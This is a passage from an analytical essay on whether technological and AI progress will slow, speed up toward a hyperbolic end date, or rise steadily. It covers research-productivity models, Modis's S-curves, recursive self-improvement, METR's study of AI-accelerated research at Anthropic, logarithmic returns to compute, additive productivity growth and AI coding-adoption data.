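where *k* is a constant and *b* measures how quickly progress gets harder. Over 42 years of Moore's law, density doubled 21 times, or about two-million-fold, and research productivity fell 18-fold. This puts *b* at about 0.2. Steady growth then requires effort to grow at *b* times the growth rate of density, which is about 7% a year. If *N* instead stays fixed from time zero, when density is $y_0$ and growing at rate $g_0$, the equation gives

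$$y(t) = y_0\,(1 + b g_0 t)^{1/b}$$

The table starts from a density of 1 that doubles every two years.

| Years after effort stops growing | Density if effort had kept growing | Density with fixed effort | Doubling time with fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 32 | 14 | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 1,024 | 77 | 4.8 years |
| 40 | about 1 million | about 760 | 7.5 years |

Density in this model keeps rising without reaching a ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The slowdown is hard to notice at first, since after four years density is only 15% below the old trend. Rising difficulty alone is therefore a reason to expect slower growth but not an S-curve, which also requires a limit on what anyone can achieve, such as the size of an atom.

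### Can effort keep growing?

Research effort still has room to grow, as defenders of the trend can point out, but that only postpones the problem. When *Little Science, Big Science* appeared, scientific workers made up about 2% of the labour force, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. More countries have since built large research systems, and a rich society could devote more of its workers to research than it does now. But going from 2% of workers to all of them takes fewer than six doublings, and after that the number of researchers could grow no faster than the workforce. AI systems that do research themselves would remove this limit, although they would still need chips, money and electricity.

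Another reply is that the decline depends on how one counts output. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper by Bloom and colleagues, accepts that progress is getting harder by their definition but questions why that definition should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage gain by the number of researchers. One could instead divide the absolute gain, such as the number of components added to each chip. By that measure, chip researchers have become over 100,000 times more productive, because each doubling now adds about two million times as many components and takes only 18 times as many people.

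This reply is weaker for the economy as a whole. If productivity has roughly tripled since the 1930s and its growth rate has nearly halved, the absolute gain each year has risen by only about two-thirds. Research effort has risen 23-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher has still fallen more than tenfold. The percentage gain is also the right measure for an exponential projection, since exponential growth requires the same percentage gain every year.

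Scott Alexander's earlier essay *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) describes the same pattern in other fields. Chemists discovered new elements at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers multiplied. The number of people publishing astronomy papers seems to have grown tenfold over about fifty years. These examples are less precise than the chip data, but they make it unlikely that rising effort is unique to semiconductors.

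### Modis against Kurzweil

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes a stronger claim than Price or Bloom. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, and that growth is usually near its ceiling by the time people find it impressive.

Modis compares a logistic curve with its matching exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a fraction *x* of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a factor of $1/(1-x)$. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he considers large enough that nobody would confuse the two. Growth that still looks exponential can therefore be at most about 13% of the way to its ceiling, which leaves room for at least a sevenfold increase.

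Modis also argues that the ceiling is not much *further* away, because a process at less than 10% of its final size cannot yet have a serious impact on society. He compares such a process to a seedling at a tenth of a tree's height, which rabbits can still eat. Kurzweil thinks that several technologies are reaching the "knee" of the curve, where their effects become dramatic. Modis replies that, if so, they must be at roughly a tenth of their ceilings, with about a factor of ten left to grow. He finds that US oil production, chip density and world population were at 7–13% of their ceilings when their growth became conspicuous.

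The argument depends mostly on the lower limit, which doesn't follow from the logistic formula. A logistic curve at 0.1% of its ceiling also looks exponential, and it can still grow a thousandfold. Whether it already matters to society at that point depends on what it measures. Computers were important in banking and science decades ago, when they had a tiny fraction of today's power. His three examples don't settle whether the limit holds, because he chose the position of each knee and had to assume the ceiling for chips.

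Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to place a ceiling. His curve for AIDS deaths in the United States, fitted to data up to 1988, levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the next several years of data followed it closely. But in 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow by less than a further factor of eight, and internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33% of the population. Both ceilings were too low, as transistor counts have since grown by much more than that and well over half the world's population is now online. His ceiling for world population depended on the period of data he used. Data from 1900 to 2009 gave a ceiling below ten billion, while data going back to the time of Christ gave 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

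In a separate response to Kurzweil, Modis accepts that new technologies take over from old ones in a chain of S-curves, but argues that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for instance, came in four waves that together form one S-curve. In his model, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and become shorter as it approaches its ceiling. When new products or technologies replace each other more and more quickly, Modis therefore sees a process nearing exhaustion, while Kurzweil sees acceleration. Modis's interpretation requires a large S-curve to exist, which faster replacement alone can't establish.

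He has since applied the idea to human history as a whole. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) dates 14 major milestones from the domestication of fire onwards. The latest is AI, which he ranks as about as important as the internet. He fits a bell-shaped curve that peaks at about the present to the complexity these milestones added, and expects the next comparable milestone around 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) concludes more cautiously that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing."

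Fourteen data points are very few for locating a peak, especially one close to the last point. The result also depends on which events count as milestones and how important each is judged to be. Rating AI as equal to the internet assumes much of the answer, since a forecaster who expects AI to transform research would rate it far higher and no longer find a peak at the present.

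## The case that growth will speed up

A better AI system can do some of the research that improves AI, whereas a better aeroplane does little to help engineers design the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that this feedback exists, but not that it must lead to an explosion. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, and shortages of things other than intelligence can hold research back.

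### From feedback to a finite end date

Kurzweil's model of computing included feedback, but it produced an ordinary exponential because the percentage gain stayed constant. Growth is faster than exponential only if the percentage gain rises with capability.

Growth could speed up if an AI system takes over some of a laboratory's coding and experiments. The researchers then get through more work and find improvements sooner, so the next system is a bigger advance than they would otherwise have made in the same time. That system speeds up their work even more, so the following advance is larger still.

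Let *H* be capability, measured by something like the time horizon. In the simplest version of the argument, the growth rate is proportional to capability, so it equals *kH*, where *k* is a constant. Multiplying the growth rate by *H* gives the absolute gain:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kH^2$$

Dividing both sides by $H^2$ and integrating from a starting value $H_0$ gives

$$\frac{1}{H_0} - \frac{1}{H} = kt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H(t) = \frac{H_0}{1 - kH_0t}$$

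The denominator reaches zero at $t^* = 1/(kH_0)$, so this is the hyperbolic curve. The time until the end date is one divided by the initial growth rate, $kH_0$. If capability starts out growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year, the end date is two years away.

### When diminishing returns win

The simple version assumes that twice the capability means twice the growth rate. It leaves out the rising difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured in chips. To include both effects, suppose that AI supplies the research effort, so that effort grows in proportion to $H^a$, while difficulty reduces the growth rate in proportion to $H^{-b}$. Then

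$$\text{growth rate} = k H^{a-b}$$

Growth speeds up if *a* is greater than *b*, meaning each gain in capability adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of further progress. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If *b* is greater, growth slows down even with AI's help. Each doubling takes $2^{-(a-b)}$ times as long as the one before, and the table below applies this ratio to a first doubling time of 12 months.

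| *a* − *b* | First three doublings (months) | Time until the end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.4 years |
| 0.15 | 12, 10.8, 9.7 | about 10 years |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12 | none |
| −0.2 | 12, 13.8, 15.8 | none |

The last row matches chip making with fixed research effort. The rows for 0.15 and 0 differ by less than four months after three doublings, so a forecaster would struggle to tell the two curves apart early on, even though only one has an end date.

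*a* − *b* may not stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which feedback speeds up growth for a while and then weakens. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Some processes are also close to their limits. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

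### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, relied partly on shrinking doubling times. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers. They gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to *a* − *b* of about 0.15. On that curve, all the doublings take ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes four and a half months, the end date is less than four years away.

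Their main argument for the shape was that a system able to do one-year tasks needs few new skills to do two-year tasks, whereas going from one day to two may require many. A system that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon. The horizon could therefore shoot upward while the underlying capability rose at a steady rate. This argument doesn't depend on AI speeding up research, which the model included as a separate adjustment.

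The physicist who writes as titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that this curve barely depends on how capable AI is today, because it reaches infinity at nearly the same time from almost any starting point. With a first doubling of four and a half months, a milestone ten doublings away arrives after about 29 months. If today's systems had a horizon a thousand times shorter, the milestone would be twenty doublings away, but it would arrive only ten months later. On a plain exponential, the delay would be 45 months.

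He also objected that the curve fits the past poorly. Extended backwards, the curve in the same example implies that the rise from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes took about nine years, but it actually took about six.

Lifland accepted some of the corrections, and he and his colleagues later replaced the model. They continued to defend shrinking doubling times as a judgement about how AI will develop rather than a fit to past data. That is a reasonable argument for considering such a curve, but it does not support the specific assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a 5% reduction, the end date would be twice as far away.

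### METR's study inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't easily tell whether feedback has already begun, because AI companies keep their best models and most of their research data private. METR therefore examined research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, records of spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report at length.

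METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

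The unreleased models affected this estimate. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7 times. thezvi thinks the released models alone could still fit a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace.

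Such an estimate can depend heavily on where the break in the trend falls. In an earlier calculation by Anthropic, reported in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year (1.86 times) with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points (4.28 times) with a break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure was based on about two months of progress. Around that time Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered it too early to tell whether a lasting acceleration had begun. METR's study covers several more months and models, so a single lucky release is a less likely explanation for its result.

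METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff said that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make the most important contributions by itself, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

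METR also found no convincing evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, compute or data would halt progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this either, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a METR forecasting study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. METR's finding covers one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't settle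 that forecast, but a roughly twofold acceleration by 2026 makes the low estimates look too cautious.

### How much weight the study can bear

The index consists of tasks that a computer can easily check, so METR may have overestimated how much Anthropic's models improved at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. But the estimate could instead be too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, mentions that some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and that the index had sometimes understated real-world effects.

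More seriously, outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which ones relied on removed material. Readers have the 1.9 figure and its interval, but must trust METR's judgement about the causes.

METR does not seem to have softened its conclusions to please Anthropic. It also reviewed both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

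Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

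Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that this could mean either that AI made coding much cheaper but the extra code was worth little, or that coding became only somewhat cheaper and the extra code was still valuable. If coding had become much cheaper and the extra code had also been very valuable, output would have risen more than eightfold.

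Estimating overall progress from staff productivity is therefore difficult, and Anthropic's estimate may have been too pessimistic. When its employees reported being four times as productive, the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up researchers' work 40-fold would much more than double the pace. METR later found that the pace had roughly doubled, alongside a self-reported gain of 12 times. This fits Redwood's view better, although other causes also contributed to the acceleration.

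### Spending, staff and new methods

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's result for training compute does not rule this out, because a laboratory also spends money on researchers, data and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. A company that hires more people and runs more experiments can progress faster even if its researchers get no more help from AI.

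The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An economist could count this as higher spending on an input, while METR could count it as greater use of AI, and both would be right. OpenAI probably spent more on agents because they had become worth the money, so higher spending does not show that feedback is weak.

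Progress may also speed up because methods change. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a hyperbolic one, to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed faster progress. Two straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models had jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A new training method can produce that pattern without any feedback from AI to research.

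*METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow after the boost from reinforcement learning, most likely in 2026–27. Anthropic's progress sped up instead, which counts against the boost being only temporary. METR thinks that causes other than AI use played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI use has accounted for a larger share since.

### Is the loop strong enough?

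Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly. Their lead author works at METR, and the paper appeared in September 2026, before METR had finished its study of Anthropic. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. This requires

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort per unit of capability} \times \text{capability per unit of efficiency} > 1$$

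The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency means how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so the return is 1. They estimate how much efficiency raises capability by comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the compute used to train them. Increasing compute by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency adds the same number. The loop is then self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

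Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the actual gain per point, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the engineers overstated the gain, so the true figure is probably lower.

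The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham's formula gives the same answer if AI has really made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times.

Other inputs also affect the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. That rate would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 17% a point. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

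Their result may appear to contradict METR's, but a loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself. Suppose that each point of capability leads, through better research, to a further *x* points. Those lead to $x^2$ more, and so on. If *x* is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + x + x^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-x}$$

If *x* is one half, progress eventually runs at twice the rate that growth in staff and compute would produce without the feedback. A return of 9% against a threshold of 15% gives an *x* of 0.6, which would multiply the rate by 2.5. METR's figures imply a somewhat weaker loop. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.8, so *x* is about 0.44. This assumes that the whole effect has already arrived, and the loop is stronger if some of it is still to come.

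If the pace doubles only once, growth is steeper but still exponential. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, *x* must keep rising, or staff and compute must grow at an increasing rate. METR's finding makes it much more plausible that AI contributes to its own progress, but it does not show which of these two paths Anthropic is on.

Even a self-sustaining loop might bring limited benefits. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow skills to keep going, so AI could become extremely good at programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while improving much more slowly at work where success is harder to judge. Advances in the narrow skills might later spread to the broad ones, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from very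 few examples.

Compute could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements have helped mainly in very large training runs. If so, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms and still gain little until their company had built more data centres. But better models also bring in revenue, which pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this second loop to be slower than the one through research.

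### Separating the explanations

The most useful number would be the gain in research effort from one extra point of capability when staff and computing budget stay the same. Anthropic's overall record can't provide it, because the company improved its models, hired people and bought more compute all at once. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest a randomised trial. For example, a company could give similar research teams equal staff, computing budgets and time, and randomly assign each team an older or a newer model. It would then compare how far the teams reduced the computing power needed to train a system of a given quality.

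If the newer model made little difference, spending would be the better explanation for the acceleration. If it made a large difference, the company could divide the gain by the number of index points between the models and compare the result with the 15% threshold. The trial would be expensive, and a few teams might progress quickly where the whole company could not, because all its researchers compete for the same chips. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would still show whether the loop was getting stronger.

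Data from the companies could narrow the question more easily. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents. They found no public data on the share that goes to agents. Anthropic has said it will publish its own analysis of the acceleration. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended withholding the details of what is driving it, because they are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Outsiders would need those details to separate the effect of feedback from that of spending.

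## The case that exponential inputs bring only steady gains

Computing power, data and research effort can grow exponentially while the results improve by about the same amount each year. Some researchers conclude this from how particular technologies respond to more computing power. Others rely on economic statistics, or on how slowly organisations adapt their work to a new tool.

### Logarithmic returns

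Suppose that a result *y* rises with the logarithm of an input *x*:

$$y = a + b \log_{10} x$$

Each tenfold increase in *x* then adds the same amount, *b*. Going from one million units to ten million improves the result no more than going from 10 to 100 did, but takes 100,000 times as many extra units. If the input grows tenfold every *D* years, the result is

$$y(t) = y_0 + \frac{b}{D}\,t$$

which is a straight line in time. If the input stops growing, the gains stop at once. This is harsher than the chip model discussed earlier, where a fixed number of researchers kept making progress because their knowledge accumulated.

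Chess shows how a logarithmic relationship can arise. If a player has ten possible moves at each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead must consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must consider a million. Each further move requires ten times as much computing. If each also improves play by a similar amount, playing strength rises with the logarithm of computing power.

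### Five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for this pattern in five fields. They collected decades of records and fitted a straight line to results plotted against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Computing power | Result | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
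| Go | Operations per second | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| US weather forecasts, three days ahead | Capacity of the weather agency's computers | Temperature error | 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Protein folding | Total computation used | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Capacity of the company's computers | Success rate of offshore exploratory wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

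The weather record is the clearest example. The agency's computing power grew by about 51% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years. The eight tenfold increases between 1972 and 2017 should have cut the forecast error by about 2.7 degrees, and it actually fell by 2.8, from 5.8 to 3.0. Forecasters would like to model the atmosphere in blocks one kilometre wide, which would require about 2,000 times as much computing power. Reaching that would take 18 years at the old growth rate, and if each tenfold increase kept reducing the error by the same amount, the error would fall by another 1.1 degrees.

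The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in results that the fitted line accounts for, which Thompson and colleagues treat as computing power's share of the improvement. But algorithms improved over the same decades, so that share includes some of their effect. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have shown by experiment that computing power helps. The weather agency, for example, tests the value of a computer twice as fast by letting a calculation run for two hours instead of one. Such tests show that more computing helps, but not how much of the historical gain it produced. In chess, the line leaves only 12% of the variation for everything else, yet Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, whom IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat in 1997.

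Two of the estimates are also fragile. The one for protein folding rests on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers Thompson and colleagues checked reported their computing power. The one for BP is that each tenfold increase in computing power added 43 points to its drilling success rate. BP's computing power rose 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would have added more than 200 points to a rate that cannot exceed 100. The estimate makes sense only together with another, that drilling became 14 points harder every year as the easy sites ran out. Computing power and difficulty both rose so steadily that the data can hardly separate their effects.

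The straight line in chess and Go depends on measuring progress in Elo ratings, which are already logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a gain of 242 points multiplies those odds by four, so chess programs improved exponentially when measured in odds.

The same ambiguity affects AI models. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so the tenfold increase makes it eight times as long. Returns to compute are therefore logarithmic when measured in index points but almost proportional when measured in hours. Temperature forecasts avoid this problem because their error has a natural unit, the degree.

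Machine learning had already transformed Go and protein folding by 2022, and the data include AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2. Weather forecasting has changed most since. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learns from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, and beat the leading European physics-based model on most measures. So a new method can break the old relation between computing power and accuracy, although GraphCast learned from weather records that physics-based models had helped to reconstruct.

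### The exponential and the logarithm

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, applies the argument to machine learning in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He looks at how error rates fall as developers enlarge their models and datasets, and sees "a breathtakingly bad exchange rate". Performance improves either with the logarithm of size or by a power law with an exponent close to zero. If the error falls as size to the power −0.05, for instance, halving it takes a system about a million times larger. Donoho concluded that nobody could afford to rely on scale for another decade, because training costs could not rise another hundredfold or thousandfold.

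In Donoho's contrast, the spread of ideas is what grows exponentially. Machine learning researchers share their data and code, and they compete in public challenges with a common test and a leaderboard. Anyone who hears of a new method can run it within minutes, modify it and publish a better version. Donoho thinks these habits drove AI's progress more than scale did. He points out that public challenges had already brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition to human level with older techniques. He argues that if deep learning hadn't taken off in 2012, the same habits and investment would have produced striking progress with some other method.

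This plausibly explains how the field got started, but Donoho does not measure the two causes against each other. His exponential also describes how many people use an idea, and that growth ends once everyone in the field has adopted it. Performance keeps rising only if new ideas keep coming. Events since 2023 also fit his account poorly. Developers have continued to increase training compute, and the leading companies have kept improving their models while sharing much less of their data and code. However, the Epoch index rose steadily while compute grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce.

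### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argued that total factor productivity in whole economies grows by a constant amount, whereas standard models assume that it grows by a constant percentage. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes total factor productivity as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. Economists calculate its growth as the part of economic growth that remains after they subtract the growth of capital and labour.

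*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) fits an exponential model and an additive model to US data for 1947–1983, then uses them to predict 1984–2019. The exponential model predicted far too much growth, while the additive one stayed close to the record. If productivity in 1947 equals 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year. That was 2.5% growth at the start, but only 1% after 60 years, when productivity had reached 2.5. In the additive model, the productivity slowdown that economists describe is the same yearly gain divided by a larger total.

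Their formal test uses data from 1890 to 2022 and lets the trend in each model drift. Each year, both models forecast productivity ten years ahead, and each is scored on how much probability it gave to the actual outcome. The scores were inconclusive until the 1960s, but by 2022 they favoured the additive model almost completely, even for someone who started out strongly favouring the exponential one. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were also 30–60% larger. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the United States rose 23-fold over roughly the same period, so exponential growth in effort has accompanied constant gains in productivity.

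Critics dispute how much this proves. One critique of the 2022 paper, summarised in a comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, is that exponentials fit the longer run better and that the linear model's recent success owes more to assumptions about random errors than to the shape of growth. Jones and colleagues accept that they cannot reject a curve that bends upward more gently than an exponential. In a later version, they make their strong claim only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive".

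Philippon finds that the yearly gain has also changed, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, when the US gain roughly tripled. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential over several centuries. The additive model is therefore useful for forecasting within an era, but it cannot predict when the next era will begin. Anyone who expects AI to matter as much as the technologies of the 1930s can accept all of Philippon's historical evidence and still forecast larger yearly gains.

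### Adoption as the limit

Growth can slow even when inventors are still finding new ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that firms now obtain more patents for the same research input, and that the link between patents and productivity has stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but the result suggests that the cause of slower growth may lie outside research.

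In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of better models from the development of products that use them, and both of these from adoption by people and organisations. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital or bank that adopts it must retrain staff, redesign procedures, satisfy regulators and find out where the system fails. Their historical parallel is electricity. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt the factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the benefits of AI to arrive over decades, however quickly its capabilities grow.

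Software is a hard test for this argument because programmers adopted AI so quickly. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. If benefits lag even in software, slow adoption cannot be the only reason.

### Writing code and releasing it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to include people using AI without the researchers knowing. They compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

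The table covers the work from writing code to publishing a finished version. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
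| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The releases figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that each stage still requires. In a standard formula of the kind they use, with the values they estimated from autocomplete, a stage's output grows by the factor

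$$y = \left(0.75\,u^{-3} + 0.25\,h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *u* is the growth factor of the previous stage's output and *h* is that of human effort at this stage. If human effort stays the same, *h* is 1, and even an unlimited supply from the previous stage raises output by only 59%. Five such stages separate lines of code from releases. Unlimited code would therefore raise releases by about 9%, hardly more than the formula gives for autocomplete's actual effect on code. Agents achieved more because they also helped at the later stages.

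More app releases have not led to more use. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which, and their data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

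The gap between 180% and 30% probably overstates how much of the gain is lost between commits and releases. The 180% is an average of individual percentages, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 200. The most active quarter of developers, who write most of the code, gained about 90%. The estimate for releases comes from a much smaller group who had already published one, although Demirer and colleagues find that the gains shrink in the same way at every level of activity. Developers may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after people adopted Docker, which is not an AI tool. Even so, the gains still shrink at later stages, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends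 smaller teams and moving people to the later stages, the kind of reorganisation that took factories decades.

### When a steady rise crosses a threshold

Those who expect larger benefits reply that usefulness need not rise in proportion to test scores. A system that makes slightly too many errors may save little time, because somebody has to check everything it does. Suppose a project needs 100 changes and a single bad one ruins it. If the system gets each change right 98% of the time, the project succeeds 13% of the time. If accuracy rises by less than two points, to 99.9%, the project succeeds 90% of the time, and the owner may decide to stop checking.

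Some of the coding data fit this. Among people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code in its first three weeks, the tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off under two successive models, and rose sharply when Opus 4.5 appeared in late 2025. But commits are an early stage of the work, and the data do not show a similar rise in releases.

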